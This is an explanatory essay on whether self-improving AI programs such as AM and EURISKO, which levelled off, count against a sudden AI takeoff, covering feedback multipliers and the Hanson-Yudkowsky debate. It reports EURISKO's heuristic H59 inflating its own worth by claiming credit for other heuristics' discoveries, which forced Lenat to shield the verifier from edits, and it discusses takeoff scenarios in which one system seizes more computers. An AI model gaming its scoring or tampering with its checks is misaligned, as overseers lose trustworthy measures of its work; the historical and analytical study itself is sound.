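# When self-improving AI programs level off: what their plateaus show about a sudden takeoff

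## Heuristics, self-improvement and takeoff: the terms of the dispute

A self-improving AI program changes its own rules, code or training based on its earlier results, so it improves without a programmer making every change. Computer scientists have built such programs for more than forty years, and many improved quickly and then levelled off. The best-known is EURISKO, which Douglas Lenat wrote in the early 1980s. It could rewrite its own rules, including the rules for rewriting rules, but it still stopped making discoveries.

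That history bears on a dispute about whether AI takeoff, the passage from roughly human-level AI to AI far beyond it, will be sudden. Some researchers expect it to last only days to months, because AI systems would by then be improving themselves. Sceptics point to the self-improving programs that levelled off. The usual reply is that weak programs would level off whether or not a takeoff is possible. The two sides often misunderstand each other, partly because "improvement", "recursive" and "plateau" each have several meanings.

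### Searching by rules of thumb

A heuristic is a rule of thumb that guides a search towards promising options without guaranteeing the best one. Suppose a van driver has three deliveries on one straight road: 1 km east of the depot, 5 km east, and 2 km west. Her heuristic is to drive to the nearest remaining stop. She drives 1 km east, then 3 km back to the western stop, then 7 km to the far eastern one, for a total of 11 km. Going west first would have taken 9 km. With three stops, she would do better to compare all six possible orders. With twenty stops, there are about 2.4 billion billion orders, but she can use the heuristic to find a decent route by looking at only 210 distances.

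Early AI research was largely about trade-offs of this kind. Newell and Simon's 1975 Turing Award lecture, *Computer Science as Empirical Inquiry*, describes problem solving as a loop of generating a candidate, testing it, and generating another. The number of candidates grows exponentially with the length of the solution. If every step offers B ways to continue and the solution is D steps away, there are B to the power D paths, so ten options at each of six steps already make a million. Chess programs of the time searched trees of about that size, while grandmasters seldom explored more than a hundred branches because they did not consider most of the poor moves. Better heuristics shrink the tree, either by proposing fewer bad candidates or by extending the most promising branch first (best-first search).

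A heuristic works only where good options follow a pattern that the program can detect. Newell and Simon point out that if solutions are scattered at random among the candidates, no search rule can do better than chance.

### Getting better, and getting better at getting better

A program can get better at a task while its way of learning stays fixed. For example, a chess program can improve by storing the outcomes of its games and consulting them later.

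A program can also change its own rules or code, which sounds more dramatic but may achieve less. In *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software*, Yampolskiy (2015) gives the example of computer viruses that rewrite their own code only to escape detection. Other programs do improve by changing themselves, but he says they find the easy improvements first, and later ones are rarer and smaller.

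Recursive self-improvement is improvement that also makes the system, or its successor, better at producing further improvement. In Yampolskiy's phrase, the system "gets better at getting better". *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (2026) offers a practical test, which is whether a change that the system keeps alters how it produces the next one. A program that writes sorting routines passes if it keeps a better method of finding them, but not if it only keeps each faster routine and goes on searching as before. On Yampolskiy's account, designing a faster kind of memory would also qualify, but buying more memory would not.

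*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) counts as recursive any arrangement of AI agents, people, automated tests and computers in which the gains from one cycle add to the capacity for further gains. Such a system could be a single program editing itself, but it could also be a laboratory where staff use the current model to help build the next one.

*Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) surveyed 1,250 papers from 2024 to 2026 and found the term "self-improvement" applied to models that revise their own drafts, models that train on their own outputs, agents that rewrite their own code, and systems that carry out AI research. Nearly all of the papers study a more modest process that the survey calls bounded self-refinement, in which a system improves against a fixed outside standard. The survey's open-ended category is narrower than recursion as defined above, because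 it also requires the system to change its own criteria for improvement.

The definition of recursion affects which programs count as evidence about takeoff. Yampolskiy describes a truly recursive system as one that, in theory, is not subject to diminishing returns. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026), which takes up his classification, concludes that no deployed system has convincingly reached that level. But if freedom from diminishing returns is part of the definition, no recursive system can ever level off, and every program that did is excluded from the evidence by definition. A weaker definition counts a system as recursive if its gains help at all with the next gains. Under this definition a recursive system can still level off, and how much its gains help is a quantitative question.

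### Good's argument for an intelligence explosion

The idea that such a process might run away goes back to the statistician I. J. Good. *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1966; some later writers date it to 1965) opens with the claim that human survival depends on building an ultraintelligent machine early. Good defines this as a machine that far surpasses every intellectual activity of any human, however clever. Because designing machines is one of those activities, an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can, and those machines could design better ones still. Good concludes that there would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion.

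Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, recasts Good's argument as a series of premises. There will be AI at least as intelligent as an average human; soon after, AI more intelligent than any human; and soon after that, AI as far beyond the cleverest human as that human is beyond a mouse. Each premise assumes that nothing prevents it, such as a war or a decision to stop. "Soon after" is deliberately loose. Chalmers stipulates decades, thinks years not unreasonable, and notes that some people would say days for the last premise. One can therefore accept Good's argument and still reject a sudden takeoff.

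Chalmers separates the intelligence explosion from a "speed explosion", in which faster computers run the designers of the next computers. Either could in principle happen without the other. If a machine-run design team needs two years to double its own speed, the next doubling takes one year, the one after that six months, and so on. These intervals add up to four years, so speed would pass any finite limit within that time if physics didn't prevent it.

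Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, describes a gradual takeoff and a sudden one. In the gradual takeoff, which lasts years to decades, the first human-level AIs are expensive and do a small part of the world's mental work. As they get cheaper, their share grows and economic growth speeds up by degrees. No single system contributes more than a small part of the progress, and although the upheaval has no precedent, people have some chance to react. In the sudden takeoff, one system can raise its own ability by rewriting its software or taking over more computers, without waiting for anyone to build a chip factory. By the time those quick gains run out, it is capable enough to solve scientific problems that make further gains possible.

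The word "unquestionably" is too strong. Even if a cleverer machine can design a somewhat cleverer one, it doesn't follow that the improvement will be large or take few resources. Yampolskiy notes that Chalmers's version of the argument rests on a "proportionality thesis", which holds that increases in intelligence bring proportionate increases in the capacity to design the next generation. If each generation's gain is instead much smaller than the last, machines could keep improving forever without becoming much more intelligent.

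### What levels off?

A system plateaus when its results level off while it keeps running. People apply the word "plateau" to at least three different records of results.

Sometimes a program's best result stops improving. A program that designs circuits, for example, may find its smallest circuit on Tuesday and nothing smaller by Friday. In other cases the rate of discovery falls, as when a program makes 40 useful discoveries in its first hour, then 20, then 10, then 5. Either can happen without the other. A program may make its best discovery after its rate has fallen, or keep making discoveries at a steady rate without ever beating an early result.

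People also use "plateau" for a program, or a whole field, that makes 40 finds in the first hour, 40 in the second and 40 in the third. The confusion is understandable, because steady progress disappoints anyone who was promised an explosion. But the total is still rising at a constant rate and shows no ceiling, unlike the total of a program that has stopped making finds.

A self-improving system could even produce nearly linear growth in intelligence. A blog post from Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy (CITP) questions Good's "unquestionably" with a model in which the speed of improvement grows only as the logarithm of intelligence. The system is recursive because every gain speeds up the next, but its intelligence at time T grows like T log T. Going from 1,000 to 2,000 units of time multiplies intelligence by about 2.2, compared with 2 for linear growth.

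The same record of progress can also count as a plateau or not, depending on whether it is measured per year or per transistor. The Global Priorities Institute's *Summary* of a sceptical paper by the philosopher David Thorstad cites findings that exponential improvements in hardware brought only linear gains in chess, Go, protein folding and weather prediction. Those gains are steady per year but decline steeply per transistor, because the best circuits went from 3,500 transistors in 1972 to 114 billion in 2022.

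### The multiplier

The standard symbol for the size of the feedback is k, the amount of further improvement that one unit of improvement produces. Yudkowsky takes the symbol from nuclear physics, where k is the number of neutrons that each neutron produces, and treats it as a return on investment.

His optimizing compiler is the simplest illustration. A compiler translates human-written code into machine instructions, and an optimizing compiler also makes those instructions run faster. Since the compiler is itself a program, it can compile its own code and produce a faster copy of itself. An ordinary compiler gains from this only once, because the faster copy applies the same optimizations, so a second pass changes nothing.

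Now suppose a compiler searches for speedups until it reaches a time limit, and its first pass makes it 20% faster. The faster copy can do 20% more searching within the limit. If speedups are proportional to the amount of searching (Yudkowsky grants that this is unrealistic), that copy produces a version 24% faster than the original. The next two versions are 24.8% and 24.96% faster than the original. However many times the compiler recompiles itself, it never gets more than 25% faster.

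The successive additions are 20 points, 4, 0.8 and 0.16, each a fifth of the one before, so k is 0.2. (That the first gain is also a fifth is an accident of the example; in general the two numbers are independent.) To find where such a series ends, call the first gain g and the total S:

S = g + kg + k²g + k³g + …

Multiply both sides by k:

kS = kg + k²g + k³g + …

Subtracting the second line from the first removes everything on the right except g. So S − kS = g, and therefore

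**total gain = first gain / (1 − k)**

For the compiler, that is 20 / 0.8 = 25. The formula holds only when k is below 1, because otherwise the later terms don't shrink towards zero. Every case in the table starts with a first gain of one point and keeps k constant.

| k | First three gains | Total gain | Rounds to reach 99% of the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1, 0.2, 0.04 | 1.25 | 3 |
| 0.5 | 1, 0.5, 0.25 | 2 | 7 |
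| 0.9 | 1, 0.9, 0.81 | 10 | 44 |
| 0.99 | 1, 0.99, 0.98 | 100 | 459 |

The total gain is 2 times the first gain at k = 0.5, 10 times at k = 0.9 and 100 times at k = 0.99. All three systems are recursive, yet they level off. When k is close to 1, a small difference in k makes a large difference to the total, and the gains shrink so slowly that an observer could easily mistake the early rounds for steady progress.

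At k = 1, every round adds as much as the one before, and the total grows without limit. Above 1, each round adds more than the last, and at k = 1.1 the gain per round doubles about every seven rounds. Whether this produces a sudden takeoff depends on how long a round lasts. The doubling takes more than three and a half years if each round is six months spent building a successor, but about a week if a round takes a day. Yudkowsky therefore matches the gradual picture to a k slightly above 1, and the sudden one to a k well above 1 with quick reinvestment. For k below 1, he sketches an "intelligence fizzle", in which returns grow only as the logarithm of the work put in. With base-10 logarithms, a million units of work yield 6 units of improvement, and reinvesting those 6 raises the total to only about 6.0000026.

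Steady, linear progress is harder to interpret. Suppose k is 0.5 and engineers add one point of improvement from outside every year. Feedback eventually turns each year's point into two, so the system gains two points a year for as long as the engineers keep working. Progress is then steady even though k stays well below 1. Using a fuller model, Burtsev (2026) concludes more generally in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* that progress can be fast without amplifying itself, and that self-amplification can begin too slowly for anyone to notice.

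The value of k can change as a system becomes more capable. If k passes 1 at some level of ability, that level is the threshold in dispute. A self-improving program whose gains died out had a k below 1 by the end, at least on the measure that levelled off. But can we tell from such a plateau whether k can pass 1?

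## AM and EURISKO: what two self-extending programs did and why they stopped

What a plateau shows about a sudden takeoff depends on why the program stopped improving. We can learn little about other programs from a plateau caused by a design fault they don't share, but much more from one caused by a limit that any self-improving program would meet. Douglas Lenat's AM and EURISKO are useful cases because he spent years trying to work out why AM had stopped, built EURISKO to fix the problem, and changed his mind about the cause along the way.

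### How AM worked

For his Stanford doctoral thesis, Lenat (1976) wrote AM, a program designed to propose new mathematical concepts and conjectures. AM made up definitions, collected examples of them and looked for regularities in the examples, but it did not prove any theorems.

AM started with 115 concepts from elementary set theory, such as union, deletion and equality. Each concept was a record with about 25 slots for things such as its definition, examples, generalisations and worth, and most of the slots were blank. All AM did was choose a slot and try to fill it. But filling one slot could produce a new concept with two dozen more blanks, so the number of possible tasks grew quickly.

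AM chose its work from an agenda, a list of tasks such as "fill in examples of sets", each with reasons for doing it. It repeatedly took the task with the best reasons and ran the heuristics relevant to it. AM had 243 heuristics by Lenat's later count, which the thesis rounds to 250. Some heuristics proposed tasks, and others filled slots or created concepts. One heuristic was that if ten times as many things fail a test as pass it, a looser version of the test might be more interesting. Other heuristics rated the concepts. *What makes a theorem interesting?* (2026) gives two grounds for a high rating, the number of examples a concept had and its links to concepts that already rated highly.

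Lenat wrote AM in the programming language Lisp, and AM stored the definition of each concept as a short piece of Lisp code that tests whether something is an example of it. The code for "set of sets" checks that a thing is a set and that each of its members is a set. To generalise it, AM could replace "set" with "list" in both places, which gives a test for lists of lists. AM then treated the new code as the definition of a concept, created a record for it, and eventually looked for examples. Other edits joined two definitions or fed the output of one operation into another.

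### From sets to Goldbach's conjecture

*Results* (1976), the thesis chapter on AM's discoveries, lists what the program did in a single run, which Lenat thought was perhaps its best. During it, AM looked for pairs of equal structures and found very few. AM then applied the rule about tests that nearly everything fails and loosened the definition of equality. One looser version, "same size", is true of any two structures with the same number of elements.

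A heuristic called CANONIZE took the two tests, equality and same size, and looked for a standard form that would connect them. AM found that it could ignore the order of the elements and replace each one with the symbol T, so that any structure with three elements becomes a bag of three T's. (A bag is like a set, except that it can contain the same thing several times.) Two structures then have the same size exactly when their bags are equal. Lenat renamed these bags "Numbers".

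Applied to numbers, AM's existing bag operations became arithmetic. Combining a bag of two T's with a bag of three gives a bag of five, so bag union is addition, and bag difference is subtraction. AM reached multiplication by several routes, including repeated addition. Another heuristic was to look at the inverse of any interesting operation, and the inverse of multiplication lists the ways to write a number as a product. For 12, these are 12 by itself, 2 × 6, 3 × 4 and 2 × 2 × 3. AM derived each number's divisors from these lists.

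AM then grouped numbers by how many divisors they have. It found no numbers with zero divisors and only one number, 1, with a single divisor, so it lowered the worth of both groups. Many numbers have exactly two divisors, and these are the primes. All the numbers it found with three divisors were squares of primes, which led it to conjecture, correctly, that a number has two divisors if and only if its square has three. When AM kept only factorisations into primes, it found exactly one for every number it tried. The user labelled this the unique factorisation theorem.

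AM also inverted addition, listing all the ways to write a number as a sum. For even numbers, the list always included a sum of only primes, and the human user named this result Goldbach's conjecture. The real conjecture, which nobody has proved, is that every even number above 2 is the sum of *two* primes. AM's version, as worded in the trace, doesn't limit the number of primes, which makes it trivial (10 is 2 + 2 + 2 + 2 + 2). However, a footnote to a later task mentions two primes, so AM may have used the stronger version.

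After Goldbach's conjecture, the run deteriorated. AM searched for numbers that are a sum of two primes in only one way, and found nothing special about them. It defined adding 0 and adding 2, and found that multiplying by 0 always seems to give 0. It wrongly concluded that if a product is a perfect square, then so are the numbers multiplied (2 × 8 = 16 is a counterexample). It composed the operation of composition with itself, which gave some enormous expressions and, in Lenat's words, "even a few -- very few -- winners". The last task on the list produced pairs of primes whose sum is also prime. One prime in each pair must be 2, so this is a roundabout way to define primes that differ by two.

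AM progressed quickly at first. *Automated Theory Formation in Mathematics* (Lenat, 1977) reports that it rediscovered hundreds of familiar concepts in one hour. Its hit rate, the share of newly generated candidates that prove useful, then fell. *EURISKO* (Lenat, 1983) describes this fall but gives no figures.

### EURISKO

Lenat first thought that AM had lacked heuristics for the new fields it opened up. It seemed simple to fix this by treating heuristics as one more field and letting the program discover them as AM had discovered numbers. He conceived EURISKO in 1976 and worked on it for the next six years.

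In EURISKO a heuristic was a concept like any other, with slots and a worth between 0 and 1,000, so heuristics could edit and rate each other. In an example Lenat gives, a heuristic called H12 had often succeeded, and another heuristic was to generalise whatever often succeeds. EURISKO made a copy of H12 in which one condition joined its parts with OR instead of AND. The copy passed a quick relevance check far more often than H12 had, but was no more often truly relevant, so EURISKO deleted it. It then wrote several rules that would have prevented the mistake, such as never replacing AND with OR in a heuristic's conditions. Most of these were bound to be too sweeping, so EURISKO followed each only with some probability and recorded how well it worked. Two became permanent, one of them in modified form.

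This is recursive self-improvement in the weak sense, because the changes the program kept affected how it made later ones. It also brought a new kind of failure. One early heuristic, H59, rose to a worth of 999, and Lenat could not at first see why. The reason was that H59 added its own name to the list of discoverers whenever another part of the program made a valuable conjecture. The heuristics could reach all of EURISKO's code, including any safeguard, so Lenat had to protect the verifier, meaning whatever judges a candidate improvement, by putting a small part of the code where the program couldn't change it. EURISKO also produced a heuristic that called for deleting all machine-made heuristics, which was itself one of the first deleted.

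EURISKO also held a description of its own control loop, the code that picks a topic, a task and a heuristic and then reviews the outcome. Lenat included it so that the program could rewrite the loop. Its attempts to do so "always resulted in bugs", he writes, which he blames on the program's limited knowledge of programming and learning. Smaller edits sometimes worked. Lisp has a fast, strict test of equality and a slower, more general one, and EURISKO went through its own code swapping one for the other. Most of the swaps were useless or harmful, but a few improved the program.

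Lenat's figures for mathematics come from about 500 hours of running EURISKO, which started with some 200 concepts. It considered about 1,000 new ones and rated 200 of them (about 20%) as interesting, and Lenat confirmed those ratings by inspection. The 200 included seven new types of slot and eleven new heuristics, so the program found only one useful heuristic for every 45 hours of running. One was to look for a fast way to compute an inverse function before using it even once, which came about because EURISKO had wasted so much time factorising numbers.

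None of the eleven was the kind of heuristic AM had lacked, a powerful one specific to set theory or number theory. Lenat suggests that mathematicians may have left little in these fields for a shallow search to find, or that he may have organised the program's mathematical knowledge too rigidly. His figures are totals, so they don't show whether discoveries came faster after the program gained the new heuristics. Without that information, nobody can estimate k from the mathematics runs.

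### The Traveller tournaments

EURISKO's best-known success was in Traveller, a science-fiction war game. In its Trillion Credit Squadron tournament, each player has a trillion credits to spend on a fleet of spaceships, and more than a hundred pages of rules govern the costs and trade-offs. A ship has about 50 design parameters with roughly ten values each, and a fleet can contain up to 100 different ships. Fleet design decides most battles, and tactics hardly matter. The game's designers had concluded from their own computer model that about 20 giant ships would be best.

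Lenat entered 146 concepts by hand to describe the game and gave EURISKO a starting fleet close to the designers' optimum. The program then changed the fleet and ran simulated battles, which took 2 to 30 minutes each. After a battle, it compared the two fleets, proposed general rules to explain why the winner had won, and checked these rules against earlier battles. If several survived, it built new fleets that each followed one rule and broke the others, and had them fight. The resulting rules guided the next round of changes.

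EURISKO's designs drifted towards large numbers of small, slow, heavily armoured ships. It found a general rule of choosing values that are nearly but not quite extreme, and the final fleet had 96 ships out of a possible 100. Some of the fleet's odder features began as accidents. In one simulated battle, a tiny unarmed lifeboat was the only survivor on its side, and the enemy couldn't hit it, round after round. EURISKO made it a rule to include such a ship, then searched for a weapon that could destroy one.

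In the 1981 tournament, a typical opponent had about 20 large ships. The first exchange of fire left the opponent with 15 ships and EURISKO with 81. After two exchanges they had 11 and 70, and after four they had 1 and 46. Most opponents resigned early. EURISKO's fleet won, and the organisers changed the rules for 1982 to rule out its main tricks. EURISKO then designed a fast, unarmoured fleet and won again.

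Many of these discoveries were loopholes. Under the rules, a hit on a ship's crew reduced the crew to the next power of ten below its current size, so 370 people became 100. EURISKO designed ships that needed 99 people and gave them 101, so the first hit left 100, which was still enough. Lenat admits that little of this applies to real navies. He thinks the program did well partly because it had no common sense, and therefore few preconceptions about what a good fleet looks like.

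The second win is the best evidence that EURISKO's discoveries helped it make further ones. The rule changes had made many of the old designs useless, but most of the general heuristics still worked. The nearly-extreme rule quickly produced a ship with almost no defences, which played a decisive part in the 1982 final. Lenat doesn't report how long the second design took compared with the first, so the size of the effect is unknown.

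The same paper records a clear case of exhaustion in one run, where EURISKO had given Traveller its own agenda, separate from other games. The agenda got shorter as the program ran out of things to try, and days later EURISKO merged it back into the general one. Lenat believed that fields often seem to stagnate before another burst of discoveries, and had designed the program to stay with a topic for a while. The Traveller agenda still shrank, although by then the program may have found most of what there was to discover in the game.

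### How much did the programs do themselves?

The fleet design took 1,300 hours of computing. About every 12 hours, or roughly a hundred times in all, Lenat went through the results, removed heuristics he thought invalid or undesirable, and rewarded those he liked. He splits the credit for the win 60/40 between himself and EURISKO and says that neither could have won alone. EURISKO came up with all the innovative designs and recognised most of their value. Lenat recognised the rest and removed faulty heuristics that would otherwise have wasted a great deal of time.

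Lenat contributed judgment, regularly clearing out EURISKO's bad rules. He had almost no experience of Traveller, and told the journalist George Johnson that he had never played it by hand. By removing bad rules, he was improving the program from outside, like the engineers in the earlier example, so the win doesn't show that EURISKO's own k was high.

AM's user helped it in a different way, by naming concepts and by supplying algorithms for square roots, factorisation and divisors when AM's own were too slow. The choice of starting concepts may have mattered more. Lenat attaches little significance to AM's discovery of arithmetic, because AM started with bags, the natural way to represent what arithmetic operates on. He also considered whether his heuristics were existing mathematics in disguise, but strongly believed that they weren't. In support of this, AM was almost as productive when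 he gave it a couple of dozen concepts from plane geometry.

The best-known criticism of the AM program is Ritchie and Hanna's *AM* (1984), a case study in research methods. They found the program's techniques "somewhat obscure in spite of the impressive performance". Their wider complaint, in the introduction reprinted in *AM* (1990), is that when researchers publish a complex program together with a theory of how it works, readers believe the theory because the program is impressive, even though the two may not match in detail. If the rules in the thesis differ from the rules that ran, a reader can't tell which ideas led the program to prime numbers.

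Lenat's own re-examination appeared directly after the critique in the same journal volume. In *Why AM and Eurisko Appear to Work*, Lenat and Brown now give much of the credit to the way AM represented concepts and less to the heuristics. They ask where the meaning of AM's discoveries "really resides", which is close to asking how much of it was in the program. They don't settle whether the published rules matched the code, but they concede that the thesis had missed an important reason for AM's success.

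Hardly anyone ran the experiments that could have settled the question. In a 1987 post, the computer scientist Dietterich complained that AM was a success for AI but a methodological failure, because nobody had done follow-up studies of why it worked and why it failed. *Discovery of Invariants through Automated Theory Formation* (2011) is milder, saying that despite these criticisms Lenat did show that heuristics for mathematical discovery can be written down formally.

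For decades outsiders could not check Lenat's claims about EURISKO, because he kept its code to himself and later said he had no copies. According to *Doug Lenat's source code for AM and EURISKO*, an enthusiast found both programs in November 2023 by searching for file names mentioned in the thesis. They were in a public archive of Stanford's old computer files, where Lenat's files had been behind a password until his death. Another user has since run EURISKO "with almost no changes" in Medley, a revived version of the Lisp system it was written for, and the code looks complete. The page mentions no attempt to repeat the mathematics runs or the fleet design. An obvious experiment would be to repeat the fleet design without a nightly review and see how far EURISKO gets.

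### Four explanations of the halt

Lenat first thought AM leveled off because it lacked new heuristics. Its rules were general ones about operations, structures and sets, and it kept using them after it had moved on to numbers and primes. It would restrict an operation, invert it or compose it with another, regardless of what it had learned about the field. People who work on primes, by contrast, pick up rules of thumb about primes. Lenat (1983), in *Theory Formation by Heuristic Search*, therefore added a step to his model of discovery in which the program occasionally uses hindsight to form new heuristics. But when he first applied AM's heuristics to each other, the results were repeatedly terrible, which made him doubt that a shortage of heuristics was the root of the problem.

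Lenat came to think that AM stalled because of the length of the code it was editing. AM blindly edited Lisp definitions, which worked while they were only a couple of lines long, because many useful mathematical ideas happen to be very short in Lisp. Lenat admits that this makes AM's success look "much more like a fluke". Each new concept built on earlier ones, so the definitions grew to half a page, and most edits no longer produced anything useful.

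A made-up example shows how strong this effect can be. Suppose definitions are strings made from ten symbols. There are 1,000 strings of length three, so if ten are useful, a random one has a 1% chance of being useful. There are a trillion strings of length twelve, so even if a million are useful, the chance is one in a million. AM did better than this because it started from definitions that already worked, but a long definition can still go wrong in many more ways than a short one.

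Heuristics were worse than mathematical concepts in this respect. Each heuristic had one block of code for its conditions and one for its actions, and some blocks ran to more than a page. Over several years, Lenat's group divided these blocks into dozens of smaller slots. For example, many heuristics printed something just before finishing, so the group made a separate slot for that step. The average piece of code shrank from 60 lines to 3, and the same kinds of edit again produced a high percentage of useful heuristics.

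This is the best supported of the explanations, because Lenat's group changed the supposed cause and the result changed with it. But the experiment was on heuristics, and nobody reports shortening AM's half-page mathematical definitions to see whether its discoveries resumed. People also did much of the dividing, and much else about EURISKO changed over those years. Lenat calls his own reasoning circular because he used his conclusions to explain the same successes and failures he had drawn them from. EURISKO also kept needing new types of slot, about one for every seven heuristics it found, and Lenat expected it to start thrashing if the supply stopped.

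Haase, who partly rebuilt both programs at MIT, attributed the stall in *Discovery Systems* (1987) to outputs that the program couldn't use as inputs. Suppose a program has 100 concepts and can combine any two. It is finished once it has tried all 10,000 ordered pairs. If it can also combine the results, the next round offers 100 million pairs. Haase calls this reuse of results closing the cycle of discovery, and a program needs it to keep going.

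Haase's main example is CANONIZE, the rule that produced numbers, which AM used only once. He found that the rule could handle only a few fixed ways of grouping lists, such as ignoring the order of the elements or changing what they are. It turned every list into a bag of identical T's, which left no structure for the rule to work on. So the rule could take AM from sets to numbers, but not to anything more abstract. Haase's own program, CYRANO, represented each number as a class, such as the class of all lists with five elements, so that the rule could group those classes in turn. When he wrote the paper, CYRANO hadn't got far enough to show whether this helped.

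Haase claims only that rules like CANONIZE contributed to AM's failure, which seems right. Most of AM's other rules could be applied to their own results. Composition takes operations and produces operations, so AM could compose its compositions indefinitely, but the results were mostly junk. Reusing results gives a program more candidates to try but doesn't make the extra candidates good.

The remaining explanation is that the programs had too little knowledge. Lenat points out that people already have a large store of facts and images, so for them there is no sharp line between recognising a pattern and seeing an analogy. AM and EURISKO had only what he had typed in and what they had derived from it. He adds that a program confined to a simulation can't discover anything the simulation leaves out. A program given a simulator of Newtonian physics might rediscover Newton's laws or restate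 them in another form, but it would never discover relativity.

Lenat's next project was Cyc, a database meant to hold a broad range of everyday knowledge. According to *Doug Lenat's source code for AM and EURISKO*, he originally planned for Cyc to supply EURISKO with knowledge. The economist Robin Hanson later used the explanation that EURISKO lacked knowledge to argue against a sudden takeoff, whereas Yudkowsky thinks it lacked insight. In Traveller, however, EURISKO benefited from not knowing what fleets are supposed to look like, which complicates the idea that lack of knowledge was the problem. Lenat thought that until programs have something like human breadth, they should work in fields that people have barely explored.

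### What each explanation predicts

None of these explanations implies that a program without the fault would take off, because its progress could still be only steady even if its hit rate never fell. But they predict different results when somebody removes the fault.

If the problem was a lack of new heuristics, a program that writes good ones for each field it enters should keep making discoveries there. EURISKO wrote good heuristics for the game Traveller and still ran out of things to try. Either the explanation is incomplete or the game had few discoveries left to make. Telling which would require a test in a richer field.

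The code-length explanation predicts that the hit rate will not fall as definitions become more complicated if the program keeps dividing them into short pieces or edits them based on what the code does. It also predicts that the hit rate will still fall in a program with plenty of good heuristics if it edits long code blindly. Both predictions are easy to test by plotting the hit rate against the length of the definitions.

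On Haase's account, a program that can use all its own outputs should be able to repeat the kind of jump that AM made once, from lists to numbers. It should go on to group the numbers, for example by their remainders on division by 12, or to build fractions from pairs of them. A long run should then contain several changes of level. Composition in AM showed that the ability to make these changes is separate from how many useless candidates a program produces between them.

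If the programs stopped because they knew too little, a program with the same search rules and more knowledge should get further before it levels off. If people have to supply that knowledge, progress will depend on how fast they supply it and will fade when they stop, so k stays below 1. But a program that could run its own experiments on the world could add to its own knowledge, and we couldn't use this explanation to predict where its progress would end.

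## The view that plateaus count against a sudden takeoff

Robin Hanson based his doubts about a sudden takeoff on much more than Lenat's view that EURISKO knew too little. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) contains their 2008 blog posts arguing about takeoff, a live debate from 2011, and Hanson's later summaries. ("Foom" is Yudkowsky's word for a sudden takeoff by one system.) Hanson thought there was less than a 1% chance that a hand-coded AI would go from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful without warning, and he took Yudkowsky's figure to be over 10%.

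Hanson doubted that one machine could get far ahead of everyone else by improving itself, but he did expect very fast growth. He thought the next big change in the world economy might take a few years at most and leave the economy doubling every week to month.

### Tools that improve tools

People have long used tools to make better tools. A more accurate lathe cuts better screws, which can be used to build an even more accurate lathe. Hanson calls an especially fast loop of this kind a storm of mutual improvement, and says such storms usually run out quickly. By his count, no more than three in human history have substantially changed the growth rate of the world economy. He asks why anyone should expect a loop inside an AI to do better.

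Hanson's test case was Douglas Engelbart, who proposed in 1962 that a team could use computers to build better computer tools, then use those to build even better ones. By 1968 his team could demonstrate the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. Yet the team doesn't seem to have become radically more productive, even at improving its own tools. Hanson doubts that seeing modern software would have helped the team much, because good tools also need thousands of small insights from a large community of builders and users.

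Yudkowsky replied that the mouse wasn't recursive enough. He argued that k stays below 1 if a computer makes people 10% better at some problems and they still do most of the work themselves. He contrasted this with a mouse that raised Engelbart's IQ by a point with every click. Hanson thought 10% was far too low, and asked why only changes to a mind's design should count as recursive. Both accept that Engelbart's loop didn't lead to runaway improvement. But the case is an imperfect test, because Engelbart lost most of his funding in the early 1970s and his team broke up.

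The underlying disagreement is about what intelligence is like. Hanson compares a mind to New York, which works well because of countless details that no one person understands. A brilliant theory of cities wouldn't let anyone build a vastly better New York all at once, because the parts depend on each other. Yudkowsky thinks intelligence is more like a car, a machine whose design someone can improve. Hanson cites research finding that most of the value of innovation comes from many small steps. Small steps also spread between teams, so a team with thirty ideas its rivals lack may find that they have thirty others.

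### Lenat's lesson and the failure of Cyc

EURISKO was an awkward case for Yudkowsky because it stopped improving, even though he called it perhaps the most sophisticated self-improving AI ever built. He blamed the halt on a lack of insight. Hanson pointed out that Lenat, who knew the program best, had his own theory that a program's architecture (its general design) mattered less than its content (what it knows).

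Hanson found this persuasive partly because it matched his beliefs about innovation. If ability comes mostly from content, a program that redesigns itself is improving the less important part. It still has to acquire many specific facts and skills, and a new design won't supply them all at once.

The obvious objection is that Hanson also backed Cyc, Lenat's database of hand-entered everyday knowledge, and Cyc did badly. In 2008 Hanson praised its "truly spectacular size, scope, and integration" and said that if knowledge mattered nearly as much as Lenat thought, serious AI projects would import Cyc's knowledge. Yudkowsky called most of that knowledge fake, saying that Cyc would contain no knowledge of the real world if random symbols replaced its English names. Hanson answered that the same treatment would ruin a person's ability to hold a conversation. By 2011 he accepted that Cyc might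 have too little content, or the wrong content or format.

Yudkowsky was right about Cyc. Today's leading language models learned from enormous amounts of text and other data, and their developers didn't need Cyc's hand-entered statements. This is evidence against entering knowledge by hand, but much weaker evidence against the idea that knowledge matters. If anything, the success of models trained on so much human writing supports that idea. Hanson also said in 2011 that most AI successes come when hardware gets cheap enough to run old methods more vigorously, and that claim has held up far better than his hopes for Cyc.

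Cyc's failure weakens Hanson's case in one respect. He expected content to build up slowly, but a language model can take in thousands of lifetimes' worth of reading during months of training. Knowledge that people have already written down is therefore a much smaller obstacle than it seemed in 2008, though a program still has to find out what nobody knows yet. The argument from plateaus still holds, because EURISKO levelled off regardless of Cyc's merits, and some reasons to expect diminishing returns don't depend on Lenat's theory.

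### Why each step might cost more than the last

In the search trees that Newell and Simon described, a program with ten options at each step must do ten times as much work to look one step further ahead. A program that does w units of work can therefore look about log(w) steps ahead. The easiest improvements also tend to come first, because they are the quickest to find.

Yudkowsky builds his "intelligence fizzle" on this argument, although he doesn't believe the conclusion. In his scenario, engineers build AIs as able as the mathematician John von Neumann. Millions of them accomplish only logarithmically more than one would, because people have already made the easy discoveries. The AIs aren't worth what they cost, and life goes on much as before.

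A program that reinvests its gains first gets log(w) from w units of work. It then adds that gain to its work and gets log(w + log(w)), and so on. The table starts with 100 units of work and uses base-10 logarithms.

| Round | Work put in | Total improvement | Gain over the previous round |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 102 | 2.0086 | 0.0086 |
| 3 | 102.0086 | 2.0086368 | 0.0000366 |
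| 4 | 102.0086368 | 2.0086370 | 0.0000002 |

Each gain is about 0.0043 times the one before, so k is about 0.0043. Starting with 1,000 units of work makes k roughly ten times smaller again. Under these assumptions, the more work a system has already done, the less it gets from feeding its gains back in.

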